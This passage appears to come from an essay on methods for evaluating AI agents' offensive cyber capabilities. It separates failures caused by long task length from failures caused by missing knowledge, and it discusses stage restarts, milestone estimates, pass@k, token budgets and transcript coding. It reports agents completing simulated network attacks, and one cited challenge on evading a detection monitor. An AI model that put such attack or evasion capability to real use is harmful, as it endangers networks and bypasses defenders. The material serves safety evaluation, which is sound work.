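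Willette and colleagues told the models not to think, so the results may overstate the problem for models that reason as they go. They also left out closed models, which in early trials often declined the task, asked for clarification or stopped early. A model that stops early may still be able to continue, so an evaluator would need to distinguish stopping early from a loss of accuracy.

### A harmless stand-in for a hazardous task

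To study task length without running a real attack, an evaluator can build a harmless administrative task on a test network. Suppose the network holds made-up staff records on many machines. The agent opens a record, reads which machine holds the next one, logs in there with a test account it already has, and updates a phone number. The updated record then shows where to go next. These four steps repeat until the chain reaches 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps.

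The network should have the same number of machines and the same amount of clutter at every length. Otherwise the longer versions would also require more searching. The step budget should grow with the task, for example to three times the required number of steps, because a fixed cap could cut off the long runs. Messages should vary in wording so that the agent can't replace the whole chain with a script.

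Before running any chain, the evaluator tests each kind of step by itself. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 97%, at which an agent would complete the 80-step chain only 9% of the time. About 300 successes without a failure would put the likely accuracy above 99%, and the agent would then complete the full chain at least 45% of the time. The single-step tests should also include steps from late in the chain, in case their content differs from that of earlier steps.

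The pattern across the four lengths can then help identify the problem. The table compares three imaginary agents. The first has a 1% risk of failure at every step. The second starts out about as reliable, but its risk grows in proportion to the number of steps it has completed. The third has to work out at the start how the records refer to machines, which it manages only half the time, but it makes no other mistakes.

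| Required steps | Constant risk | Growing risk | One missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 50% |
| 40 | 67% | 20% | 50% |
| 80 | 45% | 0.2% | 50% |

The constant and growing risks look the same at 10 steps, but at 40 a few dozen runs are enough to tell them apart easily. If success falls faster than it would under a constant risk, the evaluator can start some runs with a long, correct history and others with an equally long history that contains errors. A drop with the correct history would suggest that the model has trouble with long text, and a further drop with the errors would suggest self-conditioning.

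A good result on this task wouldn't show that the agent could carry out an 80-step attack, because the task's steps are easy, their results are clear, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. In an attack, the agent may have to choose among many possible actions and decide whether an unclear result means success. Sinha and colleagues likewise consider their own test necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world.

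A bad result is more informative, but it doesn't prove safety either. The administrative chain has only one route, while an attacker may find a shortcut or go back and repair a mistake. A different scaffold might also keep track of the records for the agent. And the stand-in can't test for hazardous knowledge because it contains none, so an agent could complete all 80 steps every time without knowing how to break into the first machine.

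## Testing each stage from a correct starting point

A harmless stand-in leaves out the hazardous steps. An evaluator can include them by keeping the real task, an attack on a simulated network, and testing it in stages. The evaluator saves a copy of the network as it should stand before each stage and starts fresh agents from each copy. Other agents attempt the whole attack from the beginning. If starting fresh makes no difference, the success rate for the whole attack should equal the product of the success rates for the individual stages.

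Suppose an attack has eight stages, and agents started fresh at each stage pass it 90% of the time. Compounding alone would give the whole attack a success rate of 0.9^8, or about 43%. If only 10% of full runs succeed, agents do worse when they reach a stage through their own work than when they start there. Lost credentials, a cluttered history or the effects of earlier mistakes might explain the gap.

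Now suppose fresh agents pass seven of the stages 98% of the time and the eighth only 12% of the time. The product is again about 10%, so if the whole attack also succeeds in 10% of runs, the stage pass rates alone account for that result. The agent probably lacks some knowledge or skill needed at the weak stage. But that stage may also be long, so the evaluator should either split it further or rerun it from the same saved copy and give the agent the fact it seems to lack.

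The comparison takes many runs because errors in the stage rates compound when the rates are multiplied. With 40 runs at each of eight stages and a 90% pass rate at each, the product could plausibly lie between 32% and 58%. Four successes in 40 full runs are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 24%. The two ranges don't overlap, but getting them takes 360 runs in total.

### Choosing the stages

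Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, offer a way to decide which stages to test. Their team at Google DeepMind began with a standard model of a cyberattack in seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Using a catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they chose typical kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, database injection and attacks on unknown flaws. (They refer to seven archetypes but list these six.)

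For each kind of attack, they look for bottlenecks, defined as stages where an attacker faces significant hurdles to further progress. They consider the time, effort and specialised knowledge a stage demands, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Recording time and knowledge separately is useful here, but these factors describe the difficulty for human attackers. A stage that takes a person weeks of searching may be easy for an agent, so only a test can show which stage stops the agent.

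Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 challenges around the bottlenecks and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far behind the leaders. It solved 12. Its solve rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. They say the model did best at avoiding detection partly because those challenges rarely required a long series of perfectly typed commands. Most of its failures on exploitation came from relying on generic strategies.

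The first explanation suggests a limit on length and the second a lack of insight, but the groups of challenges also differed in difficulty. Because the challenges are separate exercises rather than consecutive stages of one attack, multiplying their success rates would not predict anything.

Some of the challenges isolate the effect of knowledge within a single stage. When the model had to search a large file system without alerting a simple monitor, it succeeded in 50% of attempts if it could see how the monitor worked and 5% if it couldn't. Against a fuller security product, it succeeded 10% of the time either way. Knowing the detection method apparently helped only against the simpler defence.

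### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, introduced the milestone method in 2024 to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the method and test it. The evaluator chooses *n* milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order, then calculates

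P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Each term is the agent's success rate at one milestone when it starts with the earlier ones already completed. The starting state can come from a human-written "golden" solution or from one of the agent's own successful runs.

The method provides more information for the same computing. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer first account of the same work, gives the example of a task with two milestones, each with a 1-in-20 chance of success, so the whole task has a 1-in-400 chance. In 100 full runs, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second, and the chance of seeing no successes would be 78%. Running each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same amount of computing and produces an estimate with 9.5 times less variance.

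Højmark and colleagues then checked the estimates on ten harmless tasks in programming, logic and mathematics, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. They also scored the full runs in two ways, either requiring every milestone in order or looking only at the final answer. These are six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, all milestones in order | Full runs, final answer only |
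|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate freon volumes | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a sales file | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate with Fibonacci numbers | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 96% | 96% |

When a full run had to pass every milestone in order, the estimate matched the measured rate to within its 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on seven. For two of those seven, the gap was less than two percentage points and could be chance, but the gaps for the folder and freon tasks are far too large to be chance.

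The good agreement under strict scoring suggests that working through the stages continuously did little to lower these agents' performance. However, most of the tasks had only two or three milestones. The later runs also started from the agent's own earlier work wherever possible, so the stage rates already reflected any flaws in that work.

### Successes by other routes

The milestone estimates were too low because agents could reach the right answer without following the planned route. They could complete milestones in a different order or skip one. In one task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a 1-in-12 chance of guessing the answer to a later part. In another, the agent worked in marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour. Agents also sometimes solved a milestone without submitting the result.

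This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes an agent look less capable than it is. It can also hide a drop in performance when agents must complete all the stages in one run. Suppose the stage results predict a 43% success rate, and agents complete the planned route in only 10% of full runs but succeed by another route in a further 30%. The 40% total looks close to the prediction. The evaluator should compare the 43% with the 10%, and report the other successes separately because they are just as dangerous.

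### The quality of the starting state

Even under strict scoring, the estimate failed on one task, which required two edits to a program. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. The estimate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one.

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* treats the 1% success rate from full runs as the true rate, and so concludes that using the human-written solution made the estimate too high. But that 1% is one success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 4.3%. The evidence for a difference between the two starting states is much stronger. The estimates imply that more than half of the second-stage runs succeeded when they started from the human-written solution, and almost none did when they started from the agent's own.

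An evaluator who tested only from the human-written state would correctly conclude that the agent could do the second edit. But the agent usually couldn't do it when starting from its own first edit. The failures came from bad work in the first edit, which a better memory would not have fixed.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent never passes a milestone, multiplying stage rates gives zero or an arbitrary small number. Phuong and colleagues then turn to a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes *N* possible actions, which the evaluator ranks by how probable the model finds them. An expert picks the highest-ranked action that seems to make progress. If that action is in position *i*, the step contributes a factor of

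1 / (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the top-ranked action, 1/6 for the next and 1/12 for the one after that. Multiplying the factors across all steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded unaided.

This estimate was too low on all ten tasks. For repeated doubling, it was 0.4%, about what eight top-ranked choices in a row would produce, but the agent completed the task 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues attribute the error to the factor, which can never exceed 1/2 but should be close to 1 when nearly every action the model proposes would work.

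This makes the estimate especially misleading as evidence about length, because each extra step at least halves it. Even an agent that never made a mistake would seem to fail on long tasks. The expert's individual choices are more useful. If the top-ranked action works at every stage except one, where none of the proposals help, the agent probably lacks something at that stage. If the useful action usually ranks second or third, the agent is more likely to be unreliable throughout.

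*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* proposes a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio, in which the expert counts how many of the proposed actions would make progress. If three out of ten would, the step contributes 30%. The method gave 98% for repeated doubling but only 24% for the freon task, where the strict success rate was 58%. It assumes that an agent can't recover from an unhelpful action, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that correct themselves.

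### What a failed attempt erases

The danger of a set of stage success rates also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages one time in ten and has 20 attempts, with each try at a stage counting as one attempt. If it keeps every stage it has passed, it has a 13% chance of finishing. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the chance is about 0.15%, because it needs four successes in a row.

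*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what an evaluator can conclude when every test run fails. In its example, an evaluator tests four milestones ten times each and sees no successes. Under the paper's assumptions, if every failure erases all progress, the evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

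The ability to sustain a long chain of steps therefore matters less when an attacker can save progress. An attacker who could copy and restore the state of a real network would have the same advantage as the evaluator, but real attackers rarely can. More often, a failed attempt changes the target or alerts a defender.

The calculation assumes that, whatever happened earlier in the run, agents do no better at a stage in deployment than they do from its prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the stage tests don't check this assumption. It can fail when success at different stages has a common cause. Suppose an agent picks a good general approach in half its runs, and passes both stages of a task when it does and neither when it doesn't. Fresh agents pass each stage half the time, so the product is 25%, but full runs succeed 50% of the time. Such a link between stages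 could also offset a real drop in performance caused by running the stages continuously, which would make the product test look satisfied.

### Where runs stopped on AISI's ranges

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from full runs without restarts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

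If all seven failed runs stopped at step 18, that step would be worth examining. If they stopped anywhere from step 5 to step 30, scattered slips would be more likely. The average is the same in both cases. An agent with the same risk at every step and a 30% chance of finishing would complete about 12 steps in a typical failed run. The failed Mythos runs got further than that, which could mean the later steps were harder or the risk grew along the way, but seven runs are too few to be confident of either.

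Even seven stops at the same step wouldn't identify the cause. The agent might not know the technique for that step. It might have lost a password it found at step 6, or made a poor choice at step 10 that closed off the route. Or it might have reached its token limit, since progress was still rising at the limit AISI set. Starting fresh agents at step 18 and giving them the password would help separate these explanations. If they completed the step, the agent did not lack the technique.

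Cooling Tower, the 7-step attack on an industrial control system, shows the problem more plainly. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't complete it because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. As AISI noted, this failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Starting some agents beyond the IT sections would have tested that ability directly.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the success rates given earlier for Mythos Preview, 6 in 10 on The Last Ones and 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower, come from a newer version that AISI had tested by May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in its first tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's May results put it at 3 of 10 on The Last Ones. With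 ten attempts each, the differences between 2, 3 and 6 successes could be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower shows that the earlier barrier could be passed, but not whether the newer version knew more or was only better at sustaining a long attempt.

### An accidental restart

AISI nearly ran a stage restart by mistake on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

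However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login credentials, and without internet access they couldn't look up missing knowledge. The results are strong evidence that the models could complete the rest of the attack, but little evidence of whether they could complete the entry stage, which the fault let them skip.

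Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network. If a model succeeded every time from inside but only 40% of the time from outside, the entry stage would be causing the failures, either because the model didn't get in or because it got in but was poorly positioned for the later stages.

If no route was planted, the evaluator can't list the stages in advance. The evaluator could instead save states from the Astra models' successful runs and start GPT-5.6 Sol from each one. The earliest state from which Sol could finish would show roughly how much of the attack was beyond it. But the Astra models built and repaired their own tools along the way, so a saved state might also give Sol a technique it lacked.

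### What a saved state gives away

A saved state contains the results of earlier work, and some of those results are knowledge. An expert preparing the fifth stage of an attack might leave only the needed password in a file. An agent that reached that stage by itself might have collected 30 passwords with no sign of which one mattered. An agent that starts from the expert's state doesn't have to choose. Including the useless passwords would make the test fairer.

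The product test can also go wrong when the stages leave out a necessary discovery. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, for example, agents missed credentials in the company wiki that they needed next. Suppose one stage ends when the agent enters the wiki, and the next starts from a saved state that already contains the credentials. Fresh agents could pass both stages without ever having to find the credentials. If full runs kept failing, the evaluator would wrongly blame continuity. A stage should therefore end only when the agent has everything that later stages require.

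A clean state also leaves out the agent's record of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that such a record can make later steps less reliable. The evaluator can measure this effect by starting the same stage in three ways: from an expert's state, from a state the agent reached in an earlier run, and from that same state with the full record of the run. In the first two cases, the agent should get the same short briefing on what it has and what to do next.

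If success is 90% from the expert's state, 85% from the agent's own state and 40% with the record added, something in the record is causing the drop. If the rates are 90%, 40% and 40%, the agent's earlier work is the more likely cause. The drop could still come from a fact that only the expert's state contains, so the evaluator should add any such facts to the briefing and rerun the second group.

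## Adding attempts, computing budget, memory or helper agents

An experimenter without saved states can still relieve a limit on length by giving the agent more attempts, more tokens, a better memory or other agents to share the work. None of these has to add outside facts. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats the information available to a model and its computing budget as separate inputs to its success rate. In principle, an experimenter can therefore raise the budget without changing the information, but in practice an agent with a larger budget may also find out what it didn't know.

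### Repeated attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the agent has the same chance *p* of solving a task each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k for a whole benchmark as the average of this quantity over tasks, each with its own *p*. Two agents with the same score with one attempt can therefore have very different scores with ten attempts.

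Three hypothetical agents each solve about 10% of 100 tasks on one attempt. The first knows everything it needs but often makes mistakes, so it has a 10% chance of solving each task. The second knows the needed fact for only 11 tasks, which it solves 90% of the time, and it never solves the rest. The third has a 90% chance on 6 tasks, a 20% chance on 23 and none on the other 71.

| Agent | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
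|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| Missing facts | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Mixture | 10% | 27% | 29% |

Real results tend to fall between the top two rows because tasks vary in difficulty for many reasons. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the shape of the curve depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. For the agent with independent slips, every seven or so additional attempts halve the share of unsolved tasks. If many tasks have very low success rates, halving that share instead requires multiplying the number of attempts, perhaps by four. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that tasks with a success rate of exactly zero limit the share that can be solved with any number of attempts.

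The spread of successes across tasks is more informative than pass@k alone. After ten attempts at every task, the agent with independent slips would succeed between zero and three times on nearly all of them. The agent with missing facts would succeed about nine times on each of 11 tasks and never on the other 89.

Even so, failing every time doesn't prove that the agent lacks a fact. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. An agent that knows everything can also fail because the task is very long. At 99% reliability per step, it would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The experimenter should therefore compare tasks with similar required horizons.

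The opposite mistake is possible if the agent makes a new guess at the missing fact on each attempt. Ten attempts would solve each of the earlier tasks, A and B, 65% of the time, although only B has a missing fact.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of danger. For attacks that change their target, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses the single-attempt success rate, assuming the attacker gets only one chance. Where an attacker can retry, pass@k understates the threat, because refining the prompt between attempts worked better than repeating the same one.

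### Thirty web challenges, three runs each

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran three agent designs on 30 web challenges that have no public solutions. The simplest is a single agent. The second adds an evaluator that can reject a proposed action, and the third also has a planner that works from an initial exploration of the site. All three used GPT-5, with up to 50 steps per run.

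| Challenges solved in | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| With evaluator | 14 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| With evaluator and planner | 16 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Expected if every challenge had a 50% chance | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

The bottom row uses 50% because the single agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs. Its actual results were very different from that row, because it could either solve a challenge reliably or not solve it at all in most cases.

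The extra components made the agent more consistent, but each design solved only 19 challenges at least once. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19, with one run per challenge, and struggled with the same kinds of flaw. Better organisation seems to have reduced slips on challenges GPT-5 could already solve, while the other 11 needed something else.

The planner identified the right flaw in 23 challenges. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the flaw is the main bottleneck, since the attack then failed in only four of those 23. But missing the other seven flaws doesn't necessarily mean the agents lacked a fact or technique. Some of the seven were flaws in a site's intended workflow, a kind that GPT-5 has almost certainly read about, and the agents looked for standard technical faults instead. Naming the flaw in the prompt would show whether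 the agents failed only because they hadn't recognised it.

Three of the four failures after a correct diagnosis appear to come from challenges that required a web browser, which the agents didn't have. More attempts can't make up for a missing tool or a missing fact. Bouchari and colleagues attribute some other failures to long exchanges that filled the model's context, which looks like a limit on length. However, successful runs took only about 11 steps on average, so these challenges provide little evidence about longer chains of steps.

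### Larger token budgets

A bigger budget lets a single attempt run longer. AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare cyber time horizons across models, and acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so it had the knowledge and endurance for that task and only the token budget had limited its success.

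In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the 80% horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon also rose, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when its budget grew from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

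A cap on tokens cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person takes to do it, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. But the person's time includes time spent finding things out, so this relationship doesn't show what the agents used their tokens for.

If an agent's success rate is still rising at the budget cap, the cap was too low to show the agent's best performance. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

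A plateau can come from a limit on how long a run the agent can sustain as easily as from missing knowledge. AISI describes older models as struggling to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan far ahead. An agent like that gains nothing from extra tokens because it can't sustain a long run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the curve of score against token budget was flattest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. They suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the grading or the scaffold may be limiting the scores.

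Another of their results suggests that missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. When they split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often produce a better answer than the one they reached in a single long run.

A plateau is easier to interpret when we know why the runs ended. When models got no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on HealthBench and two other benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating itself. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line, 34% of runs exhausted their tokens. An even larger budget might help the runs that exhausted their tokens, but it would do little for those where the model was repeating itself.

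### When extra budget buys knowledge

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent can use a larger budget to find knowledge it lacks. It might read more documentation, explore more of the network, or try possibilities until one works. A gain from more tokens or attempts then looks like evidence that the task's length was the obstacle, even though the obstacle was a missing fact.

Even learning that an answer is wrong gives an agent information. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without any tools, so the models couldn't look anything up. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 9 percentage points without feedback, and by 25 when it learned whether each answer was correct and could eliminate wrong guesses. A hacking agent gets the same kind of help whenever a system rejects a password or accepts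 a flag.

An experimenter can repeat the test with web search and outside documents disabled, and record when the agent first finds the key fact, such as a weakness in the target. Suppose that, of 40 runs with 50 million tokens each, four succeed within the first 2.5 million tokens and 16 succeed later. If the agent found the weakness within the first 2.5 million tokens in most of those 16 runs, it used the extra tokens to carry out the attack. If it usually found the weakness later, it used the extra tokens mainly to search for it.

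The log should record when the fact first appears in the agent's tool output and when the agent first acts on it. A long gap between the two means the agent had the information but overlooked it, which more searching wouldn't fix.

Disabling search doesn't stop the agent from experimenting on the target itself, so the experimenter can also supply the fact at the start of half the runs and compare success at each budget. If success still rises steeply with the budget when the fact is supplied, the agent is using the extra tokens for more than finding it. If these runs do well on a small budget and gain little from a larger one, the agents without the fact were probably using their tokens to look for it. AISI's published curves plot success against tokens but don't include this comparison or show when the agent found the fact, so they can't be used to separate the tokens used to find it from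 those used for other work.

### Memory and context summaries

Memory aids can also bring in outside knowledge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) distinguishes between using an agent's memory to manage its context and using it to retrieve knowledge about hacking. Only context management helps with long tasks without adding knowledge. For this test, the memory should start empty and store only what the agent observes or writes during the run.

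*Big Enough to Break Out*, a 2026 study of penetration testing (authorised hacking that looks for weaknesses), reports that adding a memory layer to track what the agent had covered improved neither of the two systems tested. In the older system, it nearly tripled the reasoning time for each cycle. In the newer one, the planner had never lost access to any finding, so the memory had nothing to restore. In the failures the researchers could inspect, the transcript already contained evidence for a way forward, but the agent hadn't acted on it.

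That result is evidence against forgetting as the cause of those failures, but they could still depend on the length of the run. Failing to commit to a promising route is a planning problem, which may get worse as a run gets longer and the agent has more routes to choose from. Before adding memory, an experimenter should check whether the agent had lost anything it needed.

Context summaries are a simpler aid. When a run approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with the model's summary of them. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. But they also used larger budgets and repeated submissions, so their results don't isolate the benefit of summarising. Measuring that benefit would require comparison runs with the same token budget and no summaries. A summary can also leave out something the agent needs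 later, such as a password.

### Teams of agents

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (final version 2026, first released in 2024) shows how adding helper agents can also add knowledge. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 14 web flaws that became public after its training data ended.

The team had a planner that explored the site, a manager that chose which specialists to send, and six agents, most specialised in one kind of flaw or tool. It succeeded in 18% of single attempts and solved 42% of the flaws within five. A single agent without a description of the flaw succeeded in about 4% of single attempts and solved about 21% of the flaws within five, or roughly three flaws compared with the team's six. Given the description, a single agent solved about 75% within five attempts.

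Dividing the work probably did relieve a limit on length, since each specialist could concentrate on one kind of flaw, while a lone agent had to abandon one idea and return to another. However, a single attempt by the team could contain many smaller attempts. In one published example, the manager ran three specialists three times each and used their findings to direct later runs.

The specialist agents also added knowledge. The researchers chose five or six documents for each one, and some agents had specialised hacking tools. Their prompts included necessary details such as a user account. The choice of specialists was also a hint, since nine of the 14 flaws belonged to three kinds that each had a dedicated agent.

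When Zhu and colleagues removed the documents, single-attempt success fell by more than half, to about 9%, but success within five attempts fell by only 20%, or about one flaw. The documents seem to have made the team more reliable on flaws it could mostly solve without them. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) also found that giving an agent missing tool documentation raised its completion rate on web challenges from 27% to 38%.

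However, neither knowledge nor extra agents were enough alone. When Zhu and colleagues kept the specialists but called them at random, single-attempt success fell to about one run in 70. MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, succeeded on none of the flaws.

To measure the effect of dividing the work, the experimenter would have to give a lone agent the same documents, prompts, tools and total budget as the team. Both would probably fail to exploit some flaws. For example, the team never exploited a flaw that depended on an address that appeared nowhere on the website. Extra helpers could only have guessed that address.

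## Finding the cause of failure in transcripts

The designs so far all require new runs. An evaluator can also learn from runs that have already failed by reading their transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote, did and observed. A transcript can show where a run went wrong, but it is less reliable for telling whether the agent lacked knowledge at that point or had lost track of a long task.

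### Labelling a failed run

The evaluator should define the labels before reading the transcripts that will count, because it is easy to stretch a definition to fit an expected result. Rahman and colleagues drafted 88 types of mistake from earlier research and a first look at some failed runs, then fixed the list. Ten of the types never turned up in the data, so the list at least wasn't tailored to it. For comparing length with knowledge, six labels are enough:

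| Label | What the transcript should show | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The step required a fact or technique that the agent never had | Knowledge |
| Poor plan | The agent had the facts but chose a route that couldn't work | Either one, or poor judgement |
| Slip in a known step | The agent got a step wrong that it knew how to do | Length |
| Lost state | The agent found something earlier and later acted as if it hadn't | Length |
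| Early stopping | The agent gave up with budget left and a route open | Length, or a refusal |
| Environment fault | A tool, a server or the scaffold failed | Neither |

The coder then looks for the first error from which the run didn't recover. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and picks the earliest such error. A useful safeguard from Rahman and colleagues is to judge each step by the evidence the agent had at the time, so opening a plausible folder that turns out to be empty doesn't count as a mistake.

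Coders also need a fixed order for choosing between labels. In a pilot for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the kind of error until they had a short decision tree to follow. A coder could first check that the tools and scaffold worked, then search the earlier part of the transcript for the fact the agent needed, and rule out "missing knowledge" if the fact is there.

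Two people should independently code every run without knowing which experimental condition it came from. They should then report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The correction for chance can be large. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models gave the same label 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed half the time by chance.

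*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives some idea of how many transcripts to read. In that 2026 paper, samples of 50 transcripts from 3,211 failed runs contained every broad category of failure and 81% of the narrowest ones. But 50 transcripts are too few to measure how common each cause is. If 15 of them show missing knowledge, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

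### How far coders agree

People agree fairly well on where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels on 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. However, both of its annotators started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have raised their agreement.

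Naming the cause of a failure is harder. When Rahman and colleagues had two models sort known mistakes, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for the ten broad families but only 0.30 for the exact type. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models labelled how agents failed in six sets of tasks, and their kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

Agreement usually rises once coders have discussed their differences. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), it began low, at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. The final labels of a person and a model agreed at 0.72 on one set of failures and 0.81 on another. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached 0.88 over several rounds on 15 transcripts. An evaluator should also report the agreement measured before any discussion, which shows how much the labels depend on the reader.

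Even labels that experts have agreed on can be doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reread 29 of the failures that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own fatal error. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error.

### One wrong command, two readings

Suppose an agent has to list a county library's ten most borrowed books. The standard command for sorting a file treats numbers as text unless the user adds an option. Without that option, it ranks a book with 9 loans above one with 85.

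| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agent read a note containing a sample command, with the option, for sorting last year's loans |
| 5 | It ran the sample command as written and got the right order |
| 6–46 | It merged the records of 12 branches and removed duplicate titles |
| 47 | It sorted the merged file without the option |
| 48 | It wrote that the list was now in order of loans |
| 49 | It submitted the wrong ten books |

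One coder might attribute the failure at step 47 to missing knowledge, because the agent had only copied the command at step 5 and nothing in the transcript shows that it knew what the option did. Another might say the agent had the right command and lost it over the next 40 steps. Both explanations fit the transcript, so rereading it won't show which is correct.

The evaluator can instead ask a fresh copy of the model, with none of the history, to do the same step. The question should include a few lines of the file and ask for a command that puts the most borrowed book first. It shouldn't mention options or warn that numbers can sort as text, because that would give the answer away. Asking 20 times without the note and 20 times with it could produce any of these results:

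| Correct without the note | Correct with the note | Likely explanation of step 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The model knew the option and slipped |
| 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The agent got the command from the note and then lost it |
| 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The model lacked the knowledge, and the note didn't supply it |

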